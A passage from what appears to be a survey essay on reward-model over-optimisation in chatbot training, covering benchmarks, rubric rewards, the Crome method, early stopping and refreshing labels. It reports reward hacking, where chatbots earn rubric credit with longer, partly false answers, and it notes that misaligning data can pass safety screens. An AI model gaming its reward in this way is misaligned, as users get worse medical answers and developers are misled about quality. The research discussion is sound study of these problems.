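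These benchmark scores predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. None of the tasks tested safety, so this does not show that a high safety score predicts safer choices.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. In 17 training runs, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots when they belonged to the chatbot's model family and had learned from similar prompts. When either condition failed, the chatbots were much worse, even with reward models near the top of the benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that, among benchmarks of individual users' preferences, the best one's ranking of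 reward models had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning.

The answers in a fixed test are chosen in advance, while reinforcement learning moves towards whatever answers the reward model overrates. The reward model's accuracy on the test is useful evidence of how accurately it will score those overrated answers, but it doesn't replace testing the model on them.

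### Reading principles and checking rubrics

One response is to give the reward model part of the theory in writing. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that, like the guard models that read a written policy, receives a principle along with a question and several answers. It then scores how well each answer follows the principle. *RLBFF* (2025) trains reward models on 1,414 principles, such as avoiding repetition, and tests whether they follow principles using 487 examples on which three annotators agreed.

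Both papers introduce a fixed benchmark for this ability. A good score on either shows that a reward model can apply a principle to stored answers, but not that it would still apply the principle correctly after a chatbot had learned to produce answers that merely appear to follow it.

The evidence about optimising for rubrics is more direct. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and gives each item a weight. A language model acting as a verifier checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

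*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones. Suppose a warning about a dangerous drug combination has a weight of 5 and six minor items have a weight of 1 each. An answer with only the warning scores 5/11, while one with everything except the warning scores 6/11.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chatbot on medical and science questions with rubrics as the reward. Some runs used a weak verifier and others a strong one. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger language models checked the items for which the chatbot had newly gained credit.

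With the weak verifier, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical items at the start of training and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made similar kinds of errors, such as giving credit for half of a two-part item or for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim.

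A better verifier could not correct flaws in the rubrics. The panel compared medical answers from the original chatbot with those from the chatbot trained with the strong verifier. It preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

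About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this encouraged the chatbot to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. Their evidence is correlational, and the panel is made up of language models, which may share the verifiers' blind spots. Still, the explanation fits a general difficulty with writing a theory of harm as a list, because it is easier to list what a medical answer should mention than every way it could mislead someone.

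These rubrics failed under optimisation, although stronger verification reduced the damage. Other teams are trying to fix the rubrics or the way training uses them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a random selection of rubric items at each training step, so the chatbot has no fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training.

### Training against proxy cues

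Another approach is to teach the reward model which features cause quality and which only accompany it. Correcting for one proxy cue at a time may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that correcting for length did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

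*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method from Google DeepMind and academic collaborators that trains reward models to rely less on proxy cues without needing a list of them. The researchers first ask a language model which qualities matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To discourage reliance on everything else, the researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model has to learn not to give extra credit for length or neatness.

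On RewardBench, an older benchmark, one Crome model had an average accuracy of 87.8%, against 81.2% for a standard reward model built on the same language model. On safety, its accuracy was 87.1%, against 77.5% for the standard model. It was also more robust to 21 of 23 types of change that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

Crome also kept its advantage under some optimisation. When Crome and the standard reward model each selected the best of 4 answers, a judge preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the other model's in 14%, with the rest tied. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%, still about two to one. But choosing among 32 answers is mild optimisation compared with choosing among thousands, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the chatbot itself did not change. These results therefore do not show how Crome would perform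 in a long run of reinforcement learning.

Crome's developers supply its causal model as an assumption, so the causal theorems discussed earlier do not clearly favour this approach. They assume that an answer's true quality depends only on the attributes that matter, and they rely on a language model to list those attributes. If the list left out whether an answer could help a stalker, the method would not train the reward model to account for that.

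### Stopping early and collecting new labels

A developer could accept all of this and still defend proxies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimisation improved the answers before it made them worse, so a developer who stopped near the peak would end up with a better chatbot than they started with. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that the right amount of optimisation depends on how many comparisons went into the reward model.

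A developer may not be able to detect the peak from the reward alone. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. To find a warning sign that didn't require a panel, they had the chatbot write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability it would assign to the same answers without the rubric. This probability stopped rising within 100 training steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify what the rubric had left out.

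The developer can also refresh the reward model by collecting comparisons of the chatbot's current answers. In the example of added words, let *a* be the points for correctness and *b* the points per extra word. The original comparisons established only that *a* + 50*b* = 2. Suppose annotators now compare short correct answers with wrong answers that are 60 words longer, and choose the correct ones 88% of the time. This adds the equation *a* − 60*b* = 2. Together, the two equations give *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, so the refreshed reward model gives no points for extra words.

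This is a good argument that a reward model need not contain a complete theory of quality or harm. Annotators can supply the missing judgements as new cases arise. Relying on them works best when errors grow gradually and do little damage before anyone notices, as with padded answers. It is riskier when one bad answer could help somebody build a weapon.

Other safeguards can come under similar pressure. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model trained on it misaligned, meaning inclined to act in ways its developers did not intend.

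Refreshing also depends on annotators who can recognise the new errors. Suppose they choose the padded wrong answers 55% of the time. The second equation is then approximately *a* − 60*b* = −0.2, and the solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.02, the same faulty rule as before. More comparisons from these annotators would only make the developer more confident in that rule.
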